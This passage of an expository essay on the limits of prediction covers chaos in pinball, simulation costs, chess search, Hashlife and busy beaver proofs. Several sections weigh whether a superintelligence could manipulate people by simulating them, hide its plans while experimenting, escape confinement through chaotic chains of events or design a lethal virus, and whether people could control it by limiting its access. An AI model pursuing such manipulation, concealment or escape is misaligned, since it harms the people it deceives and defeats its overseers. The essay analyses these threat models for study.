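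If the price repeatedly fell to 8 cents or less, another trader could buy a hundred shares for at most $8 and receive about $10. Similar traders exist for every other gap between the price and 10 cents, however small, so the price must converge to 10 cents. The same argument applies to the other nine digits.

The argument depends on the digits of pi being hard to predict, in the sense that no efficient method of choosing places, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out digits among which 7s are noticeably more or less common than one in ten. Nobody has proved this. If a fast way to predict the digits existed, a trader could use it, and the logical inductor's prices would have to move away from 10 cents towards $0 or $1. The 10% therefore depends on there being no such shortcut.

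Andrew MacFie's *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) uses probability and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved mathematical statements. MacFie connects this model with Doron Zeilberger's semi-rigorous proofs, which make a claim very likely without fully proving it, and comments that such proofs would be inherently subjective. Logical induction also allows some subjectivity, because different logical inductors can assign different prices to the same sentence.

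Two logical inductors can assign very different probabilities to the same digit, because the guarantees apply only in the long run. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. It could therefore assign a 99% probability to a 9 in place 10¹⁰⁰ every day for the next trillion days and still meet the definition. The theory explains why 10% is right for late digits in general, but it doesn't require 10% for any particular digit on any particular day.

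Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and their bounds on how quickly its beliefs improve are poor. It also doesn't choose which computations to run, so it can't apply Pettigrew's rule about which ones are worth the resources they use.

### Being right as often as expected

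A reasoner is well calibrated if the claims it gives a certain probability are true about that often. If 80% of the things it considers 30% likely turn out to be true, people can't rely on its probabilities. Someone who makes a thousand bets like Savage's, giving each digit a 10% chance, is well calibrated if about a hundred of her guesses win. She can then work out what a bet is worth, how much to pay for a hint and when to stop guessing and compute, without knowing any of the digits.

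Calibration also requires caution about claims that look certain. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, no evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore argue that a reasoner shouldn't get stuck at either value without a proof or disproof. Someone who gave the Exponential Time Hypothesis a probability of exactly 1, for example, could not update on a refutation of it.

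But calibration alone is a low standard. Someone who computes the digits and is certain of each one is as well calibrated as someone who gives every possible digit a 10% chance, and would win every bet between them. A reasoner who hasn't computed the answer can still improve on equal probabilities by noticing patterns. If a program's outputs always fall between 1 and 5, someone who notices this can rule out every other number without running the program. A superintelligence would probably notice many patterns that people miss, so it could give much more informative probabilities.

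If distant digits of pi have no usable pattern, however, a superintelligence would win Savage's bet one time in ten, the same as anyone else, until it had computed the digit or learned it from someone who had. It would guess twenty digits in a row correctly about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

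## Whether these limits would hold a superintelligence back

A superintelligence that can't name a distant digit of pi loses little, because almost nothing else depends on that digit. The limits would matter more if it needed equally difficult predictions to design a machine, win a war or persuade people. Some writers think many important tasks require such predictions, so that even a superintelligence would be only somewhat better at them than people are. Others think a capable agent would seldom need a prediction it couldn't make.

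### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Some tasks leave little room above human ability because people already do them almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe. Others leave little room because they are so hard that no mind could do them well. Heninger and Johnson say these harder tasks have a low ceiling. They argue that chaos creates low ceilings and use pinball to show how.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* reduces the game to three round disks of radius R, arranged in a triangle with gaps of at least L between them. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball changes direction only when it hits a disk. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

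Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance apart:

1. Let b be the distance between a ball's path and a parallel line through the disk's centre. The ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from that line, where b = R sin θ.
2. If b differs by a small amount db between the two balls, θ differs by dθ, where db = R cos θ dθ.
3. Each ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the paths of the two balls now diverge by an angle of 2dθ.
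4. After travelling the distance L to the next disk, the balls are at least 2L dθ apart. That is 2L/(R cos θ) times the original gap, and since cos θ is at most 1, the gap has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R.

For disks with a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, this factor is 5. After 12 bounces, a starting difference of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than a disk's radius, so if one ball hit the next disk in the middle, the other would miss it. Heninger and Johnson conclude that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, however good its computers were, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing the starting position more precisely than an atom's width.

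This overstates the quantum limit for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle would allow a starting position precise to about 10⁻¹⁷ m, which is enough to predict about 22 bounces. Heat and the atomic roughness of surfaces would limit prediction sooner. But the exact number of bounces matters less than how slowly it rises with precision. Going from 12 bounces to 22 takes ten million times more precision, and 100 bounces would require a starting position precise to about 10⁻⁷² m.

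*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) finds the same pattern in a simpler process. A number starts at 0.5, and each second it is replaced by its square minus 1.9. If the number is a position in metres and the starting measurement is off by 10⁻¹⁰ m, the forecast stays within 50% of the true value for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more precise extends this to 74 seconds. Even a measurement at the Planck length of 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, would extend it only to about 154 seconds. For one example of three bodies moving under gravity, the same improvement extends the forecast from 1,865 seconds to 10,394. The paper therefore argues that machines with vastly more knowledge than people would be only modestly better at predicting and planning.

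### How chaos differs from irreducibility

The 12-bounce limit comes from imprecise knowledge of the ball's position, not from the amount of computation needed, which is what irreducibility concerns. In the simplified pinball game, following a ball from an exactly known position takes only easy geometry.

A process can be chaotic and still have a shortcut. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at every step and drops the whole-number part. If the starting number is 1/7 but someone measures it as 0.143, the error of 1/7,000 doubles at each step and reaches 0.59 after 12 steps, which makes the forecast useless. Someone who knows that the number is exactly 1/7 can skip straight to step 1,000,000 by finding the remainder when 2 to the power 1,000,000 is divided by 7. The remainder is 2, so the answer is 2/7. With Rule 30, the starting row is known exactly, since it has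 one black cell, but nobody knows a shortcut to the later rows.

Predicting a pinball 100 bounces further ahead takes about 70 more decimal digits of starting precision, and the computer has to carry those digits through the calculation. Some processes may be chaotic in this way and also have no computational shortcut. Forecasting such a process n steps ahead takes n steps of arithmetic on numbers whose length grows in proportion to n, so the work grows at least as fast as n².

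### Predicting people

Chaos can also increase the computation a simulation needs by ruling out coarse-graining, the replacement of a detailed description with a simpler one. A brain simulation would need the least computation if it described each neuron with a few numbers. Heninger and Johnson argue that this fails if neurons amplify small differences inside them. The simulation would then have to include proteins, and also atoms if proteins amplified small differences too.

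AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), also by Heninger and Johnson, collects estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain at different levels of detail. Modelling neurons and their connections takes between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Including proteins and other small structures raises this to about 10²¹, and including the random motion of molecules raises it to 10⁴³, at least 10²⁶ times what the neuron-level model needs.

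In the parts of the brain where neurons behave chaotically, small differences typically grow substantially in less than a second. AI Impacts concludes that where a person's behaviour depends on this activity, even the best simulation that physics allows would stop matching the person after about a second.

A superintelligence might manipulate someone by simulating them, trying thousands of messages on the simulation, and sending the real person the one that worked best. This method fails if nobody can simulate that person's brain accurately. Heninger and Johnson suggest that a superintelligence would instead have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as everyone does now, and that even the best rules might not give it precise, long-term control over anyone.

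The evidence that brains are unpredictable in this way is incomplete. Neurons can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson say nobody knows which behaviour dominates in the brain as a whole. They also accept that people are often predictable.

A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay objects that people already manipulate one another without any simulation. A fraudster can tell a story that many people believe and change it when someone looks doubtful, without predicting what a particular victim will be thinking days later. AI Impacts proposes testing how far manipulation can go by studying the most effective brainwashing that people have carried out, but its researchers hadn't done this at the time of writing.

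Another commenter finds some comfort in the chaos argument. If a machine's influence over a person faded unless constantly renewed, a nature retreat would be enough to clear that person's mind. This would not help people who kept talking to the machine every day.

### The cost of simulating matter

Simulating materials takes a lot of computation even without chaos. Quantum mechanics describes all the electrons in a material jointly, so an exact program can't follow them one at a time. If the program allows 10 positions in each of the three directions of space, one electron has 1,000 possible places and two have a million joint arrangements. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, and so 10⁸⁴ arrangements. The direct method stores a number for each arrangement, so it would need more numbers than there are atoms in the visible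 universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations, and they pay for accuracy with time. The cost of a common rough method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while the cost of a more accurate one grows with the fourth power. Suppose that for 100 electrons the rough method takes a minute and the accurate one takes 100 minutes:

| Electrons | Rough method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
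| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Complexity theorists would count both methods as efficient, because the computation each one needs grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. That is little help to someone who wants an accurate answer for 10,000 electrons. A superintelligence that designed a new material or a molecular machine purely by calculation would face the same trade-off. If the design had several parts, errors in one calculation would carry over into the next.

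These are the requirements of known methods, though, and nobody has proved that a better one can't exist. A quantum computer could in principle represent all 10⁸⁴ numbers in the joint state of about 280 quantum bits, although nobody could read them all out.

A superintelligence could also get the answer without simulation by making the material and measuring it, as people do. But it would need a laboratory, and experiments take time and often fail. If it had to hide its plans from people, each experiment would also risk revealing them. The difficulty of simulation might therefore slow a superintelligence down considerably without preventing it from getting the result.

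*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) quotes an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that combines the computational demands of simulation with the problem of missing precision. He argues that forecasters have to simplify their models because the computation needed for exact simulation grows exponentially. Each simplification adds errors, which accumulate as the forecast reaches further ahead. Beyond a certain point the uncertainty overwhelms the forecast, and more computing power doesn't help. Lawrence concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

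*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the fear that an AI could rapidly become superintelligent by modifying itself. It argues that the AI would need to quickly get better at predicting its environment, and that self-modification can improve its predictions only within limits.

Sotala replies to Lawrence that a limit on prediction doesn't show that people are close to it. He cites a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asked questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new kind of missile by a certain date. The tournament used Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.5. The best forecasters scored 0.25 by the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others, and 0.07 by the end of the second. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other people's forecasts 100 days ahead.

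Most of these forecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects, yet they did better than professional analysts with access to secret information, so the professionals had evidently been well short of the limit. But Sotala also reports an earlier study by Tetlock in which experts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took this to mean that the task was impossible. There seems to be plenty of room to improve forecasts made months ahead, but perhaps very little for those made decades ahead.

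### An advantage over rivals

People who doubt that these limits would protect anyone often point out that a superintelligence would be competing with humans, who face the same limits. One commenter on the pinball post argues that the AI "just needs to beat humans" and doesn't have to overcome physics to do so.

Nobody knows the result of perfect play in chess, for example, though simpler games have been solved. In tic-tac-toe, the players can fill all nine squares in only 362,880 orders, so a computer can easily check every game and confirm that perfect play leads to a draw. Checkers is a far larger game, but researchers finished solving it in 2007 and found that it is also a draw. In chess, if each player has about 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ ways to play the next ten moves on each side. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* describes a search by the chess engine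 Stockfish that examined about 17 billion positions in four hours. At that rate, going through all those sequences would take about nine quadrillion years.

Chess engines skip most possible sequences of moves and cannot follow every game to its end. Even so, the best engine has been stronger than the best human player since 1997, according to AI Impacts. The engine's imperfect play doesn't help its human opponent, whose play is even further from perfect.

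*Limits of the Technological Singularity* uses chess to argue the other side. In its experiment, the engine Stockfish chose moves in 100 middlegame positions from games it had played against itself, using searches of different sizes. The experiment compared these choices with the three best moves from a search of 17 billion positions. Stockfish did no better after examining about a billion positions than after examining about 8 million. Once a search had covered about 500,000 positions, doubling it changed the engine's move only about 5% of the time.

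These diminishing returns are real, but they apply to longer searches by the same engine. The experiment couldn't detect good moves that Stockfish would miss even in its longest search. The paper mentions that AlphaZero, a program based on neural networks, had "crushed" Stockfish in a 1,000-game match, so a better player was possible.

Small advantages can also be enough to win. According to the same paper, a player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games, and a machine that can predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading. The paper predicts that such machines will take many people's jobs, but argues that they are unlikely to "run circles around us" because their advantage would be modest and people could use other machines as tools against them. This defence works only if people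 can trust their tools and those tools are nearly as good as the machines they face.

A commenter on the pinball post who accepts the limits replies that intelligence can't make up for every disadvantage. In the board game Go, the weaker player can be given extra stones at the start to offset a difference in skill. With enough of them, an average player would beat even an infinitely intelligent opponent that could only make legal moves. The commenter infers that people can control AI systems by limiting their information and their access to machinery. This seems right about Go, and it would be reassuring if people planned to keep a large advantage over AI systems. Another commenter replies that people are instead giving AI systems as many advantages as they can.

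### Plans that avoid the prediction

Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers, and repeat. This strategy doesn't rely on the kind of prediction that is impossible according to the 12-bounce argument. Heninger and Johnson describe the strategy and explain that it works because it avoids the chaotic parts of the board. But they also write that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently.

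The longest reply to the post argues that the experts disprove this claim. The post treats its limit on prediction as a limit on skill, but never works out how high a score a player could reach. Another commenter quotes a tweet in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern claims that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue. If so, chaos does little to limit even human scores.

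In real life, a player who cared only about the score could also break the rules. The long reply lists nine ways to do this, including moving the ball with magnets, reprogramming the machine and gluing fake numbers over the display. None of them requires predicting a bounce. The same reply describes an agent with two buttons. One starts a completely unpredictable process, and the other gives the largest possible reward. The agent should always press the second button, and it never needs to learn anything about the unpredictable process.

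On this view, choosing a good plan includes choosing one whose steps are easy to predict. Engineers already do this when they put a train on rails instead of calculating where it would roll on open ground. AI Impacts similarly argues that any intelligent being has a reason to reduce the chaos in whatever it designs. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, says that brains cope with an irreducible world by exploiting its pockets of reducibility.

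The reply shows only that an agent can avoid chaos when a predictable route to its goal exists, and some goals have no such route. If the goal were to predict which disk the ball will hit on its thirtieth bounce, without touching the machine, the expert's skill with the flippers would not help. Someone who wants to know whether it will rain on a wedding next year is in much the same position, although she can hire a tent in case it does.

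### Steering with and without feedback

An agent can sometimes control a chaotic process instead of avoiding it. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argues that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because a tiny push now has a large effect later. In the simplified pinball game, shifting the ball's starting path sideways by less than half an atom's width would move the ball by a centimetre after 12 bounces.

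But to choose the right push, the agent would have to know where the ball would go without it, and that requires the same precision as a forecast. An agent that can push only once, at the start, therefore loses control of the ball at about the same bounce where it can no longer predict the ball's path.

With repeated pushes, the ball can keep bouncing between the disks indefinitely. Suppose a camera measures the ball's path after each bounce to within 0.1 mm, and a device corrects the path just as accurately. By the next disk, the error has grown about fivefold to 0.5 mm, but the device then corrects it again, so it never gets larger. The camera can be a million times less precise than the atomic measurement that allowed only 12 bounces, because no one has to predict the path more than one bounce ahead.

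The long reply to the pinball post gives real examples. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds without constant correction by control systems that are fast but not very intelligent. A pendulum can balance upside down without anyone measuring it if its pivot vibrates fast enough. The reply concludes that an agent short of fast reactions, good predictions or strong interventions can often make do with more of the other two.

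One commenter who defends the limits agrees that chaotic systems can be steered, but "only with ongoing intervention". If an agent loses contact with the system, the errors start growing again and the agent's influence fades. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust what they do from day to day.

Other agents make steering harder still because, unlike a pinball, they can resist. People who notice that an agent is steering them can counteract it, and if they react faster than it does, they can cancel its influence without being as intelligent. They could also base their decisions on random numbers that the agent can't predict or affect. This would protect people best against a distant agent that acts rarely, and least against one that is always present and reacts faster than they do.

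When control fails, an agent may still be able to prevent the damage. The long reply suggests that someone worried about hurricanes could disrupt them as they form or steer them later. If neither worked, they could change taxes and insurance to persuade people over several decades not to build houses on the coast. This last plan requires knowing that storms will keep coming, but not forecasting any particular one.

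### How many tasks need the prediction

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Critics of the pinball post accept its mathematics, and the post accepts that people fall far short of the best possible performance on many tasks. AI Impacts also concedes that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant, so only some chaotic systems are truly unpredictable.

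Both sides can also reject one kind of story about what a superintelligence could do. In a version that AI Impacts describes, a confined AI says something to its keeper that slightly changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets, which starts a chain of events that ends with deadly factories of microscopic machines. The chain passes through too many chaotic steps for any mind to plan it. A critic of Heninger and Johnson's essay would expect a sensible AI to come up with plans that don't depend on unpredictable things instead.

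Researchers disagree about how many consequential tasks require a prediction that no mind could make, or that would take too much computation. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. AI Impacts summarises their evidence from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities on average than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose decisions concern a longer future. If intelligence adds little to long-term decisions, a chief executive with AI advisers might make them about as well as a superintelligence.

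Heninger and Johnson think this argument's conclusion is probably false. Chief executives may need charm as well as intelligence, which would explain the Swedish figures equally well. A more intelligent agent would also have some advantage even in chaotic situations, because good rules of thumb are hard to find.

Anyone who argues that unpredictability would hold a superintelligence back also has to explain why people have achieved so much despite it. The weather, markets and other people were just as unpredictable for our ancestors, and humans still built cities and travelled to the moon. To show that a superintelligence could do little more, they would have to show that humans have already found most of the predictable patterns worth finding. That is hard to believe while science continues to progress.

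Irreducibility has played only a small part in this dispute. With chaos, people can at least calculate how fast errors grow, as with the fivefold growth at each bounce. Nobody has shown that designing a drug, running a company or winning an election requires an irreducible computation. The existing proofs concern either problems that mathematicians built for the purpose or general problems with specially constructed hard cases. The claim that irreducibility would hold a superintelligence back in practice is therefore a guess about which tasks matter and how they work.

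Two commenters on the pinball post disagree about one such task, designing a virus that could kill everyone. One thinks no AI could do it by computation alone, because evolution would strip out features that didn't help the virus spread, and getting around this would take a lot of laboratory work. The other points out that people designed an mRNA vaccine in two days, though testing, manufacturing and approving it took a year or more, and asks whether anyone would bet the planet that a greater intelligence couldn't come up with such a virus. The first commenter wouldn't make that bet if the AI had access to enough laboratories.

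## How much can be learned without running every step

Irreducibility would hamper a superintelligence less the more often it could avoid running a process in full. Sometimes reasoning gives the exact result sooner, and sometimes an approximate result is good enough. People already use both shortcuts, and their successes and failures give some idea of what a better reasoner could gain.

### Skipping ahead in the Game of Life

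The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, is a cellular automaton on a square grid where each cell has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Zwirn describes one arrangement of cells that turns into a clown's face after 110 steps, and argues that people can discover such outcomes only by running the rule.

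Hashlife, an algorithm devised by the programmer Bill Gosper, often finds the exact result without running every step. It relies on the fact that a cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step. The state of the middle 4 × 4 cells of an 8 × 8 square two steps from now therefore depends only on the square's current 64 cells. Hashlife works out those 16 cells once and stores the result. If the same 8 × 8 pattern turns up again, anywhere on the grid at any later time, Hashlife looks up the result.

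It then uses the stored results to make longer jumps:

1. It covers a 16 × 16 square with nine overlapping 8 × 8 squares and looks up the middle of each, two steps later.
2. The nine middles fit together into a 12 × 12 square.
3. It covers this with four overlapping 8 × 8 squares and looks up their middles, another two steps later.
4. These four middles form the central 8 × 8 cells of the original square, four steps later. Hashlife stores this result too.

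Hashlife's jump doubles each time the side of the square doubles. For a square about a million cells wide, it can jump 262,144 steps at once.

Hashlife works extremely well for a glider gun, an arrangement that fires a small moving pattern, called a glider, every 30 steps. After a million steps there are more than 33,000 gliders, and an ordinary program has to move them all. But the same squares keep recurring in the stream of gliders, so Hashlife has little new to compute each time it doubles its jump. Going from a million steps to a trillion takes only about 20 more doublings. Zwirn uses the gun as another example of something that people can discover only by simulation. Someone may well have to run the gun for a while to discover that it fires every 30 steps, but they don't have to run it for a trillion steps to find out where the gliders will be by then.

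Hashlife gains nothing when squares rarely recur. There are 65,536 possible 4 × 4 squares but about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible 8 × 8 squares, and a disorderly pattern keeps producing new ones. Hashlife then has to work out nearly every square in the pattern from scratch, and it spends time and memory on a table it hardly uses, so it can be slower than an ordinary program. A one-dimensional version would have the same trouble with Rule 30. If its rows are as random as they look, a row of two million cells will almost never contain the same block of 50 cells twice.

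No improvement to Hashlife could make every pattern as easy to compute as the glider gun. People have built universal computers in the Game of Life, so an algorithm that did so would find the result of any trillion-step computation after a few dozen doublings. The time hierarchy theorem rules this out.

### Proving that a program never stops

Running a program can show that it halts, but not that it will run forever. To learn that, a mind, however fast, has to reason about the program.

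The busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, tests how far such reasoning can go. The nth busy beaver number is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of 0s. Anyone who knew this number could run any n-state machine for that many steps and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never halt. Since no general method can decide which programs halt, none can compute every busy beaver number, but people can still try to find them one at a time.

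The first four busy beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the fifth number, somebody had to show that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever. The computer scientist Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it.

An online group called bbchallenge, most of whose members had no academic post, completed the proof in 2024. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. A five-state machine has ten instructions, and each can take 21 forms, which gives nearly 17 trillion machines. Many of these differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never use. The proof avoids such duplicates by starting with a machine that has no instructions, running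 it until it needs one, and then trying each possible instruction at that point. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, which the proof settles as follows:

| Method | Run forever | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs and a search for loops | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Closed sets built from short strings | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Other closed sets | 6,617 | 0 |
| Conversion to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |
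| A separate proof for each machine | 13 | 0 |
| Runs of up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |

A machine is in a loop if it returns to exactly the same tape, position and state, because it must then repeat what it did before. More often, a machine repeats itself while moving along the tape. Running each of these machines for 130 steps and checking for loops is enough to settle almost 97% of them.

A closed set is a collection of situations that a machine can't leave once it enters. In chess, we know without tracing its moves that a bishop that starts on a white square can never capture a piece on a black square, because every move takes it to another white square. Similarly, we can prove that a machine never halts by finding a closed set that includes its starting situation and no situation in which it halts. The set may include many situations that the machine never reaches, so even an approximate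 description of what the machine does can prove that it never halts.

The 13 machines that needed separate proofs were much harder. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, which would take about 10³⁵ years to run at a billion steps a second. Researchers found the loop with a program that skipped long stretches of the run, and then proved that the program was correct. The last machine to be settled, Skelet #17, needed a proof almost 7,000 lines long.

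A person can follow even the record machine's run of 47 million steps with 14 small calculations. At certain points in the run, a single whole number x, which starts at 0, describes the entire tape. If x is 3k, the next value is 5k + 6. If x is 3k + 1, the next is 5k + 9. If x is 3k + 2, the machine soon halts. The values are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last is 3 × 4,094 + 2, so the machine halts soon after reaching it.

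With six states, this kind of reasoning becomes necessary even for machines that halt. The current record holder takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is the value of a tower of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on. The number of twos in the tower is itself the value of another tower, which contains 65,536 twos. No physical computer could run the machine to the end, but a computer-checked proof shows that it halts.

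### Antihydra

According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, 608 six-state machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, or 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately. One is Antihydra, which researchers identified in June 2024.

Simple arithmetic describes Antihydra's long run. A sequence starts at 8, and each later number is 3/2 times the previous one, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, 681 and so on. A counter starts at 0, rises by 2 for every even number and falls by 1 for every odd number. Antihydra halts if an odd number arrives when the counter is at 0. Eight of the first twelve numbers are even and four are odd, which leaves the counter at 12.

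If odd and even numbers were as random as coin tosses, the counter would rise by an average of half a point each time. The chance of it ever falling from a to the value at which Antihydra halts would be about 0.618 to the power a + 1. Researchers have followed the sequence until the counter passed a billion, so the chance would now be less than one in 10^200,000,000.

But the sequence isn't random, so this doesn't prove that Antihydra runs forever. Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probability models can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when it provably never does. They expect a proof for Antihydra to be very hard to find because its rule resembles the one in the unsolved Collatz conjecture. They call such machines Cryptids.

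Antihydra shows why a shortcut through a process may not be enough. The arithmetic already lets people skip most of the machine's steps. A superintelligence could follow the sequence much further than people have, but this would settle whether Antihydra halts only if it does halt. Otherwise, it would need a proof, and nobody knows whether one exists. The same difficulty arose with the Gemini-based system in *At the Limits of Computability* (2026). Its rules for eleven six-state machines resemble Collatz problems, so its developers propose provisionally classing the machines as Cryptids.

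Reasoning can sometimes settle a long-open question. Researchers have built a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, is false. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's model. Romero (2026), in the newsletter article *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the proof's 17 million lines of Lean code have passed several independent checks. If the proof is right, the machine never halts, which nobody could have learned by running it.

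Proof also has limits. A 748-state Turing machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove from ZF that it does. A mind that accepts only proofs from ZF therefore cannot determine the 748th busy beaver number. A superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms, but it would have to trust them without a proof from the old ones, and larger machines would raise the same problem.

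### Coarse descriptions of complicated automata

An approximate description helped to settle exact questions about five-state machines. It is also useful when someone wants to know only the general features of a process's behaviour. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied this in *Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata, Emergence, and the Predictability of Complex Systems* (2006). They merged neighbouring cells of an automaton into larger ones and looked for a simpler rule that the larger cells followed. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, reports that they found one even for rules that he classes as irreducible, such as Rule 110.

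Rule 146 gives a small example. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. From a random starting row, the rule produces an irregular pattern. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black if all three cells are black, and white otherwise.

Under Rule 146, a black cell next to a white one always turns white, and white cells that turn black never form a run of more than two. Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. So if the cells are grouped into blocks of three, a block is all black after three steps only if it and the blocks on both sides were all black before. This is Rule 128 applied to blocks, and it has an easy shortcut. A stretch of black blocks loses one at each end every three steps,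 so a stretch of 21 shrinks to a single block after exactly 30 steps.

The prediction is exact, but it leaves out most of what happens. A white block could contain any of seven patterns, and the coarse rule doesn't distinguish between them. In a random row, about one block in eight is black. After three steps, about one in 512 is black, and after six, about one in 33,000. The coarse picture soon turns almost entirely white, while Rule 146 continues to produce an irregular pattern.

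For Rule 110, a coarse description can lose even more. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example turns it into Rule 0, which makes every cell white. One way is to divide the row into blocks of five cells and call a block black only if it reads 01010. Rule 110 produces a 0 only from 000, 100 or 111. Whenever it produces 010, the first 0 must come from 111 and the last from 100. The middle 0 of 01010 ends one 010 and begins another, so it would have to come from both 100 and 111, which is impossible. Therefore 01010 never appears after the starting row, and every block is white from then on.

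This holds for any starting row, including one that makes Rule 110 carry out a long computation. But someone who wanted the result of that computation would learn nothing from a row of white blocks. A coarse-graining helps only if it keeps the features its user cares about, and finding a simple rule for some features doesn't show that one exists for the others.

### Prediction by degrees

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out only predictions that meet the strictest standards. He is responding to the philosophers Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman, who use irreducibility to explain emergence, large-scale behaviour that seems unpredictable from a system's parts. He says that nobody predicts any physical system with perfect accuracy, so if a system counted as emergent whenever it couldn't be predicted perfectly, everything in nature would be emergent.

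He considers several definitions of irreducibility. One, based on the halting problem, implies only that no single method works for every program and every input. Many separate methods could together still handle most cases. The five-state proof supports him, since it combined several partial methods and a few individual proofs to settle all 181 million machines.

Irreducibility might instead mean that no method's running time grows more slowly than that of running every step. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that growth rates guarantee a difference only as the time approaches infinity. He imagines a colony of bacteria that doubles every generation. Adding the new bacteria one by one takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, while doubling the total takes n steps. An inefficient version of the doubling method can still be slower until the tenth generation.

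He is right that we can't tell from growth rates alone when the difference will start to matter. But in his own example it matters soon after the tenth generation, and by the hundredth, adding one by one takes more than 10³⁰ additions.

Under another definition, a process is irreducible if predicting it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. One NP-hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every town on a list once and returns to the start. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that solving it for 100 towns would take 10⁶² centuries, even with every atom in the universe working on it. That is far too high for the best known methods, one of which takes about 10³⁴ steps. But his main point is that people rarely need the shortest route. Fast methods find good routes, and he mentions an experiment in which an amoeba found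 approximate solutions to such problems.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make a problem easier, though. Suppose that travel between two of the 100 towns costs $1 if there is a road and $1,000,000 if there isn't. A round trip of all the towns costs $100 if it uses only roads, and more than $1,000,000 otherwise. If a trip by road existed, a method that always came within a thousand times the lowest cost would find a trip for at most $100,000. The method would therefore reveal whether a trip by road exists, which is an NP-hard problem. Approximate methods work well for real salesmen because, with real distances, going straight from one town to another is never longer than going through a third.

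### When only the exact answer will do

Some questions have no useful approximate answer. With a good cipher, a 128-bit key that has one wrong bit won't decrypt the message. A proof with one false step may prove nothing, and a program that checks for a dangerous bug is of little use if it only reports that the software resembles other software without the bug. In Savage's bet on a remote digit of pi, a guess of 6 loses whether the digit is 7 or 2.

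A person can still be more or less confident in a prediction about such questions. But she has no reason to assign anything other than equal probabilities to the possible values of the millionth cell of Rule 30's centre column, or of a remote digit of pi, unless she finds a pattern or does the computation.

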